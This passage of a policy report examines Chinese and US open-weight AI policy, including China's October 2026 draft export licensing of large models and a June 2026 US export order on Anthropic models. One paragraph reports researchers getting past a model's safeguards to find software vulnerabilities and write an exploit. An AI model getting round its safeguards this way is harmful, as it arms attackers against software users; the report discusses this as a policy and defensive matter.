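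Governments also support developers as investors and customers. Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, has raised money from state entities as well as from Alibaba and Tencent. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models. Luong adds that the government subsidises users' access to existing models and purchases of model licences.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the state has mostly created favourable conditions for open-weight development and rarely subsidised it directly, although some local governments have begun to offer money to organisations that work with open-source communities. They consider the state's long investment in engineering education especially important because it produced many of the researchers who now build these models.

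Luong links state support to the growth in Chinese open models, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025 by Epoch AI's cumulative count. The American total rose from 213 to 622 over the same years. The growth also followed ChatGPT's launch, which led companies everywhere to build models, so the effect of the subsidies cannot be determined from these counts. Totals also depend heavily on the counting method. Chinese officials claimed 1,509 open releases in July 2025, and some counts include every adapted version of an existing model as a new one.

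### Orders and rules on release

DeepSeek's history suggests that companies took the lead in publishing weights and that the government adopted the strategy once it was already working. Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level symposium only after the company's V3 model attracted wide attention. Interconnects argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until then, and that companies chose openness to catch up with American competitors and gain users quickly.

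The government could still direct companies. Developers register their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, which had registered 820 models by early 2026. In late 2020 the authorities began a crackdown on the country's largest technology platforms, and news reports in 2025 described travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives. A company that publishes weights freely does so with the state's tolerance, even if nobody ordered it to.

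The regulator's formal work on open models has dealt mainly with their dangers. Its September 2025 framework for AI technical standards emphasised the risks of open-source models. The official who promised open models to the world in July 2026 also said that China would speed up key standards and pilot a system of ethics reviews. Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a July 2026 Financial Times report that regulators were asking leading AI companies whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely.

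### Why companies publish weights

DeepSeek began as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a private hedge fund that finances it, so it had less need than most start-ups to earn money from its models immediately. In a 2024 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, Liang said that "open source is more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earns respect. He also argued that a closed model gives its owner only a temporary lead, because others will catch up.

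Companies can more easily afford to publish models that are cheap to train, but the $294,000 that DeepSeek disclosed as the training cost of its reasoning model R1, cited by Kotasthane and colleagues, cannot be the full cost. It almost certainly covers only the post-training that turned V3 into R1. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 would buy 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed, while R1's total is estimated at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kotasthane and colleagues also give an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026. Few companies could give away something that expensive without another source of income or investors willing to wait.

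Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, earns money when customers run its Qwen models on its servers. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open-source models will increase demand for AI, including the computing needed to run it. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34% from a year earlier and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers who build on free Qwen models. The revenue figures do not separate those customers from others, and a cloud company can also sell access to models that it keeps closed.

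Companies without a cloud business must find customers another way. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in March 2024 that he would probably not publish a leading model if he had one, and that openness suited "the laggards". By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang described the decision as partly belief and partly market strategy. He gave the example of a start-up that trains a specialist legal assistant on top of K2. K2's licence is permissive, but it gives Moonshot some publicity by requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model.

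In an interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". They can learn from each other's releases, and their free models make it harder for American competitors to charge high prices. Competition has also pushed reluctant companies to publish their models. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

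A widely used model also helps a young company recruit researchers and attract investors. Luong cites MiniMax, a Shanghai company whose share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. Many researchers want to publish because it earns them credit among peers abroad. A company that closed its models could lose some of them, although there are no figures on how many.

### Whether chip shortages explain the releases

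Developers who cannot get enough chips may publish weights so that other people can host their models. Training a model takes a fixed amount of computing, which a company can assemble over months, but the computing needed to answer questions grows with the number of users. US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best chips for both. According to Luong's figures for 2025, the largest Chinese training run was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest American one was xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times as much.

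Kotasthane and colleagues reject the chip shortage as a main cause of open releases. They point out that Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity, and Luong notes that data centres in regions with cheap electricity were only 20 to 30% busy in 2025. Older chips can also handle much of the work of running models. Most importantly, Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company and publishes the most models, while some smaller developers with fewer chips first tried to sell access to closed ones. Meta, which faced no export controls, also published its Llama models.

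These examples show that a company can have good reasons to publish even when it has plenty of chips. They are less informative about start-ups such as Moonshot, which recommends at least 64 chips to serve K3. Idle data centres in inland China may have the wrong chips for a model that large, or charge more than a start-up can pay. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai work under tighter limits than Alibaba, and that DeepSeek and Z.ai rely on other companies' computing to reach customers. A shortage of chips probably makes openness more attractive to these developers without being their only reason for it.

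### The two loops

Luong's paper argues that open models strengthen China's position through two feedback loops. In the first, which is digital, a company publishes a model, other developers adapt it, and their improvements and methods help the next generation of models, which attracts more users. DeepSeek, for example, trained a smaller reasoning model on top of Alibaba's Qwen and claimed that it outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fine-tuned another Qwen model to describe videos, and in late 2025 it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

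The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer installs a small model, such as one that spots faulty parts, and the work generates data that isn't available on the internet. The manufacturer uses this data to improve the model, which can then do more jobs. Luong describes a Guangdong factory where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. Because the models are small, this loop depends much less on the advanced chips that US export controls restrict.

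In 2025, Yang Zhilin said that publishing weights does not help a company improve its base model, which casts doubt on the digital loop. Someone who downloads a model sends nothing back unless they publish their own version or share their data. Companies can still learn from the methods and models that others publish, as Lee describes, but this benefit is slower and less certain than getting data directly from users.

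The evidence for the physical loop is also thin. The savings at one factory show that the model was useful, but not that its data improved later models. Luong acknowledges that strict data laws limit sharing between companies, and quotes Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie, who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". She writes that whether China's approach reflects preference or adaptation to necessity "is an open question", although Kotasthane and colleagues present her paper as describing a deliberate doctrine.

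If the second loop works as Luong describes, a compute cap would do little to stop it. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which sixteen H100s could do in about 45 minutes. That total is far below 10²² FLOP, the strictest proposed threshold for monitoring. Luong's argument is about chip controls, and applying it to caps is this report's inference.

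### How widely people use Chinese models

Low prices help explain why Chinese models have spread. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, compared with $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Nobody can count every copy of an open model, so researchers use several partial measures to estimate how widely these models have spread.

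| Measure | Result | What it misses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, August 2024 to August 2025 | Chinese developers 17.1%, US developers 15.8% | Downloads from other sites, and whether anyone used the files | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| New adapted models on Hugging Face, September 2025 | 63% built on Chinese models | Models that companies adapt and keep private | Meinhardt and colleagues |
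| Models adapted from Qwen | Over 100,000 by the end of 2025 and over 200,000 by mid-2026 | How many people use each one | Luong; Kotasthane and colleagues |
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter | Chinese open models 1.2% in late 2024, nearly 30% in late 2025 | Requests sent straight to a developer, and private hardware | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| Visits to language-model websites, August 2025 | US models 93% | Use through other software, and private hardware | Luong |

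The lead in downloads is narrow, and about two-thirds of the downloads went to models credited to neither country. Automated systems can also inflate the counts by downloading the same file many times. The figure omits downloads from ModelScope, which Alibaba set up in 2022 as an alternative to Hugging Face because China restricts access to the American site, so the true Chinese share could be higher.

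Luong's count of adapted versions includes fine-tuned models, merged models and copies that are only compressed to save memory, so a compressed copy counts as much as a product with a million users. The count does show that developers often start from Qwen, and the share of new models built on Qwen is a better measure of current habits than the running total.

OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Its users can switch models easily, so they may be more sensitive to price than large companies that sign contracts with one supplier. Counting tokens also favours models that write long answers or reason at length. These biases cannot fully explain the rise from 1.2% to nearly 30%, but the figures cover only one marketplace, not AI use worldwide.

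Website visits lead to nearly the opposite conclusion. In December 2025, ChatGPT received about 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million, according to Luong. Both results can be true because people who chat with an assistant in a browser tend to choose American products, while many developers build on Chinese models that their customers may never hear about.

The popular claim that 80% of US start-ups use Chinese base models is weaker than it looks. Luong cites it as a rough estimate from a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the version that Interconnects quotes, the partner, Martin Casado, was guessing at an "80% chance" that companies in his own portfolio were using a Chinese model. Casado sees many young companies, so his guess is informed, but it is not a survey of American start-ups.

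In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme decided to build its main language model on Alibaba's Qwen3. The decision may also bring Alibaba's cloud business customers from across Southeast Asia. Singapore can keep the version of Qwen3 it has downloaded even if Alibaba stops publishing new ones, but customers who use an open model through a foreign company's servers depend on that company to keep the service running. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa.

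## China's 2026 proposal to control exports of its strongest models

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of the country's strongest AI models. Publishing a model's weights would count as exporting them, but the ministries promise to approve licences for publication almost automatically.

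The proposal would extend China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 edition, the catalogue has one list of technologies that may not leave China under any circumstances and a much longer list of technologies that companies may export only under restrictions. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that recent additions mostly covered methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries, fields in which China dominates world production. The catalogue already includes some AI technology. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its US business to an American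 company.

### The ministry's meetings with AI companies

In July 2026 Reuters, citing three people with knowledge of the talks, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent the previous month meeting leading technology companies about whether to limit foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and officials from the state planning agency took part, according to *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, 世界新聞網's Chinese-language account of the Reuters report. The talks covered closed models, some open-weight models, and unreleased models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of core AI technology as crimes under national security law. They had not made a decision, and any limits might have applied only to future models.

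The Financial Times reported in the same month that the ministry was considering limiting foreign downloads of model weights while still letting foreigners use the models through the cloud. Some companies objected that stricter controls could slow Chinese AI and weaken its position abroad, according to a Taiwanese account of that report, 聯合新聞網's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」*. According to 張's *中美角力｜憂技術外洩 內地擬收緊外國訪問國產AI模型權限*, The Wall Street Journal described another option, a stricter review before release, after which officials could make a company delay publication or keep certain foreign users out.

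The sources gave security as the main motive. Officials were closely watching Anthropic's Mythos model, which they thought might find software vulnerabilities that the United States could use against China. They wanted China to have comparable tools. They also feared that technology shared by Chinese companies could help others attack China.

All three reports relied on unnamed sources, but the October draft supports much of what they described. It covers model weights, training data, chip designs and foreign takeovers of technology companies, all of which the Financial Times had listed. It is milder on downloads than the options officials had reportedly discussed.

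### What the ministries would ban or license

The proposal, formally Announcement 48, lists 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. AI accounts for six of the bans and 17 of the licences, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

The AI bans concern sensitive uses and sensitive data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, lists four kinds of technology:

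- software that uses AI to write malicious code and evade detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- high-performance AI agents for use in those same systems;
- large models that a company offers as a service after training them on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data rules;
- certain systems for checking whether media are genuine, when companies use them to manage the risks of sending network data abroad.

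The licensing list is broader and includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, tools for detecting synthetic media, designs for some AI processors and memory chips, technology for computing clusters, and agents that pass tests of how well they plan and carry out tasks. The entry that matters most for open-weight releases covers the "core technology" of large models. JT&N and ChinaTalk both report that this includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and techniques for training or running the model more efficiently.

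A company could therefore need a licence even to send its training methods alone abroad, and the most advanced rivals may want those methods more than the weights.

### The three triggers for large models

A model falls under the core-technology entry if it meets any of three conditions:

1. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
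3. Its capabilities are at a "global leading level", which the ministries define as a place in the world's top ten.

English-language reports disagree on how these conditions combine. The Straits Times describes a licence for models that are trained on "important data" and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. Under that reading, a huge model trained entirely on public web pages would need no licence. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post account in which the draft covers models trained on important data and, separately, models that meet the thresholds. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the condition as size or leading capability and does not mention a data condition.

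JT&N and ChinaTalk, which give the two closest readings of the Chinese annex, agree that exceeding any one of the conditions on compute, size and capability is enough. JT&N calls the three conditions alternatives (替代性) and treats important data as a separate entry. It adds that the exceptions to the data rule do not exempt a model from the core-technology entry. That would make little sense if the two entries formed a single test, so The Straits Times probably merged two neighbouring entries.

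The top-ten condition is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, a ranking can come from major testing organisations or large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, and can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, global usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The ministries name no official ranking, and existing ones often disagree. A small, cheap model could qualify because developers call it very often, even if many other models are more capable. The ministry says most of the proposed entries have specific technical thresholds, but this condition leaves officials wide discretion.

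### Why a parameter count catches more Chinese models

No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had used 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by ChinaTalk. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models did exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

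The difference comes from K3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about one in 27 of the model's parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the training took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Using all the parameters for every token would have raised that to about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the compute threshold. With its actual design, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, roughly ten times K2's total.

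Companies that are short of chips have a strong reason to build models this way, because the extra parameters add capacity without a matching rise in training compute. ChinaTalk argues that a compute count therefore makes Chinese models look weaker than they are. The 10²⁶ figure originated in US policy, where President Biden's 2023 executive order, a January 2025 export rule and a California law all used it. The Ministry of Commerce says it consulted international practice. The figure suits American training runs better than Chinese ones. Luong's paper estimates that xAI used five times that much compute on Grok 4 in 2025.

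A parameter count is also easier to check, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters, whereas outsiders usually have to estimate training compute. But ChinaTalk warns that developers could keep their models just under 2 trillion parameters. The count also doesn't reflect improvements that leave a model's size unchanged. For example, Moonshot improved Kimi K3.1 Pro through more post-training, but it is the same size as K3.

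Models too small to meet the size condition can be dangerous too. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model on hacking tasks in Barry's analysis for Epoch, yet no Z.ai model exceeds 2 trillion parameters. The ministries could still control such a model through its ranking or the entry on vulnerability discovery. More models will probably meet the size condition soon. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Z.ai and others to do so, and The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

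### The separate rule on training data

According to JT&N, the ministries would also require a licence to export a model of any size that a company trained on important data and offers as a service, and would ban the export if the company used core data. Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

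JT&N points out that the proposed rule differs from China's existing controls on sending data abroad. A company might keep every training record inside China and still need a licence to send the weights to a foreign customer. The rule makes some sense because models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data when prompted, but it also covers models that do not reveal the data directly.

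There are two exceptions. One applies when the public can lawfully obtain the important data. The other applies when four conditions are met: such data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, they have not substantially improved core research capabilities in the field, the developer has taken the necessary safety measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output. If the ministries measure the share in tokens, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could include up to 15 billion tokens of important data, which may be why they added the other conditions.

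### How the draft treats open release

The ministry's central test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to its published answers to questions, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces in full. Much of a Chinese AI company's foreign business would need no licence, because customers who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface receive answers but no weights. The table shows how the ministry would treat a large model that meets one of the triggers.

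| How the model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Use through a website, app or programming interface | No licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| Weights or methods that are already public | No licence |
| New open release of weights | Licence, with automatic approval |
| Running the model on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
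| Private delivery of weights to a foreign customer | Licence, with ordinary review |

For open releases and the other cases with automatic approval, the ministry promises that a company can "basically" export as soon as it reports. JT&N cautions that companies cannot rely on this until the final rules appear, and Akin notes that the ministries have not published all the details. The answers do not explain what happens if an official objects after a company reports a release, which is probably the most important question for anyone who depends on Chinese weights.

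The exemption for devices is also unclear. JT&N notes that the ministry has not defined what counts as a lightweight version, and that a small distilled model on a phone is very different from a complete base model on a customer's server.

The rule excludes public technology, so it cannot affect K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July. It also would not affect any model that a company publishes before the final catalogue takes effect, which gives companies a reason to publish large models early. Automatic approval would not help a company publish something on the banned list, because banned technologies cannot get a licence.

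### The registration duty already in force

Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November 2026, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. But one part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies has had to register the export first, even if it was already under way. ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the catalogue came with this requirement.

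A company must register if it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses one for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. The company must report the technology's exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and expected price, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The rule on foreign owners follows the case of Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, and Chinese regulators later forced the companies to undo the deal.

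None of these cases mentions open publication, which has no particular recipient and no price. ChinaTalk suspects that the ministry had it in mind anyway, because the form includes a question about exports made without a contract. Two companies' actions support this reading. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing (IT之家, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*).

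Neither company had a model above 2 trillion parameters on Epoch's list. They may have registered because of a top-ten ranking or another entry in the draft, or as a precaution, since exporters must judge for themselves whether the duty applies. If it was a precaution, that would suggest the rule already affects more companies than the thresholds imply. The announcement came from a state outlet and shows only that two well-known companies got through the process within a week. Any company that had decided against publishing would not appear in it.

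Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data could also be related to the new controls. A model with weaker hacking skills is less likely to fall under the entry on vulnerability discovery. But Moonshot had to choose the data before training, so it probably made this decision before the ministries published their draft. The US and UK governments had also tested K3's hacking skills in July, which may have influenced the company just as much.

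### Whether Beijing is closing its models

The proposal can look like the start of a retreat from open weights. Officials spent the summer discussing whether to restrict downloads, and three months later they proposed export licences for weights. The size threshold would catch more models each year as companies build larger ones. The promise of automatic approval would be easy to withdraw, since the ministry says it will keep adjusting the catalogue. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance", and that Beijing had targeted industries where China has a growing edge.

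But the draft seems poorly suited to stopping open releases immediately. The ministry offers open-source work its easiest approval process, excludes everything already public, and says that most AI technologies will remain free to export. It also says it consulted major companies and took their views into account, so the objections raised in July may have softened the draft. State media then publicised two successful releases, presumably to reassure other companies. By early December, the evidence suggested that the government wanted the power to stop a release but had probably not decided to use it.

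Officials could use that power to hold back a model with dangerous hacking skills, the reason the ministry emphasises. They could also use access to Chinese models as leverage in a trade dispute, as China can with rare earths. The ministry has already promised easier exports for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries founded in July. Washington briefly used a similar power in June, when it asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its strongest models. It later lifted the restriction.

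The draft's most significant feature for a compute cap is that it regulates the transfer of models but not their training. A Chinese company could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP without breaking the proposed rules, then apply for a licence to publish it. The controls would therefore cover something compute caps do not, the release of a finished model to people who could not have trained it, though for now officials intend to approve nearly every open release. Beijing could plausibly treat the publication of K3 as Moonshot's own business decision, but that would be harder for a model published under an export licence.

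## US support for open models since the 2025 AI Action Plan

In late 2026 the United States had no general licensing rule for AI models like the one China has proposed. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has encouraged American developers to publish their models' weights but left the decision to them. It has also briefly cut off foreign access to two closed American models and looked for ways to discourage Americans from using open Chinese models.

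### The Action Plan's section on open models

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 (archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In a short section on open-source and open-weight AI, it gives three practical reasons to want such models. Start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, organisations with sensitive data can avoid sending it to a vendor, and academics often need weights and training data for rigorous experiments.

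According to the 2025 AI Action Plan, open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". The White House wants America to have leading open models "founded on American values", but it leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and limits the government's role to creating a supportive environment. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

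The Action Plan's section on open models ends with five recommended actions, none of which would pay a company to train or publish an open model. The most unusual is to build a better financial market for computing, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, Nathan Lambert writes that a group wanting 1,000 chips often has to commit for two or three years to get a low price. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what training Kimi K3 may have taken, in about four months. A start-up that needed only one such run would still have to pay for the rest of the contract.

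Two actions concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme through which the National Science Foundation gives researchers computing, data and models. The White House wanted more technology companies to contribute to the pilot and a lean, permanent organisation to run it. Lambert supported this but noted that NAIRR gives small amounts of resources to many people, which does not help anyone train a leading open model.

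The White House also asked its science office to write a new national plan for AI research. Under the last action, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, is to convene companies and others to help smaller businesses adopt open models. Lambert thought this would be hard to do but valuable, because American companies publish few open models mainly for lack of a business reason.

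### Research computing, funding and adoption since 2025

Some money was already moving towards AI when the plan came out. Lambert pointed to the National Science Foundation's proposed 2026 budget, which would cut most fields but increase funding for AI and a few others. A recent budget law also let companies count AI training costs as research spending for tax purposes, although Lambert thought this would mostly help large companies. Neither measure depends on whether a developer publishes its weights.

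A permanent NAIRR was still a proposal in 2026. The American Leadership in AI Act would establish it with private funding (WeVote Project, *American Leadership in AI Act*). Its sponsors introduced the bill on 27 April 2026, and it went to seven House committees (LegiScan, *American Leadership in AI Act*, 2026). A separate package of 11 bills, covering subjects including federal AI research funding, cleared the House Science Committee in July. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

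Congress has also considered measures to increase adoption. On 1 September a House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from using American open models and to work with companies to remove those barriers. The department would also have to publish comparisons of the cost, performance and adoption of American models and those of foreign adversaries, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). Much of this overlaps with the task the White House gave NTIA in 2025, which suggests that the bill's sponsors considered that work insufficient. The bill must still pass the full committee, the House and the Senate, and it will lapse if that does not happen before the session ends in January 2027.

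Reuters reported in September that a US government website used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

### American open-weight releases

OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, about two weeks after the Action Plan. The plan cannot have prompted the decision to build them, since training and testing a model takes much longer than that. By December, many Chinese models ranked above the best gpt-oss model in rankings based on users' votes.

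Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, formed the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026 and the Open Secure AI Alliance in July. It sells chips to people who run open models from any developer, and it publishes instructions for running Kimi K3 on its hardware. It therefore benefits commercially from open models generally, while the White House wants American ones. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and the start-up Reflection AI has published a model called Beam.

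These releases have not closed the gap. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American developers offer no open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. Over seven months, the committees interviewed and collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The Republicans who chaired both committees wanted to reduce the use of Chinese technology and so had reason to emphasise American weakness, but other evidence on usage supports their finding.

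Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026, counted in tokens (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Reuters found that the three most-used models there in October were all Chinese. On another marketplace, Vercel's AI Gateway, open models took 54% of tokens on 25 August, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Users of both marketplaces are probably sensitive to price, so the figures are weak evidence of which models are stronger.

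Price explains much of the difference. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, though the gap between GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 in January was fourfold. Uren points out that the committees did not estimate what companies spend to run open models on their own machines, which could widen or narrow the price difference.

Flexibility is another reason companies use open models. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility", but it told Reuters that its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The company, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

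American developers still make the strongest closed models, so publishing the weights of one would immediately change the comparison. The Action Plan gives OpenAI and Anthropic no reason to do this, and charging for access to their best models strongly discourages it.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. It could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

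The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the finding was minor, but if its tests are right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something that a Chinese model could already do.

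On 26 June, Commerce exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new automated filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the US law firm Mayer Brown, finds the legal basis novel in two ways. Commerce treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier policy had dealt with its weights or source code. It also treated answering a user over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The provision Commerce cited concerns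 military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The order also conflicted with the administration's stated policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security that disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance approval for developing or distributing AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The executive order instead set up a voluntary framework in which companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)). Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the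 government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the result an ad hoc regulatory environment.

Both Anthropic models were closed, so the company could switch them off and later restore them with better safeguards. Neither step would have worked if Anthropic had released the weights. Early testing therefore matters more for open models, because it happens while the developer can still decide not to publish them.

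### Distillation and access to American chips

American officials say Chinese developers built their models partly by distilling American ones. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction companies found guilty of this. The House committees say federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The committees also criticize American companies that help supply Chinese developers with training data.

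*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had imposed no penalty for distillation by mid-October. By then, Anthropic had on its own restricted users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If distillation has helped Chinese developers as much as officials claim, such defences would slow their open releases without any rule on publication.

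Commerce instead restricted access to computing. Its interim rule of 16 November requires American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. That many H100s would need nearly a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP, and newer chips would need less time. The rule therefore restricts large training runs much more than the small amounts of post-training that can improve a published model.

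Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work against open-weight models, but only at certain chokepoints. One is access to chips, which Washington already controls.

### Proposals to bar Chinese open models

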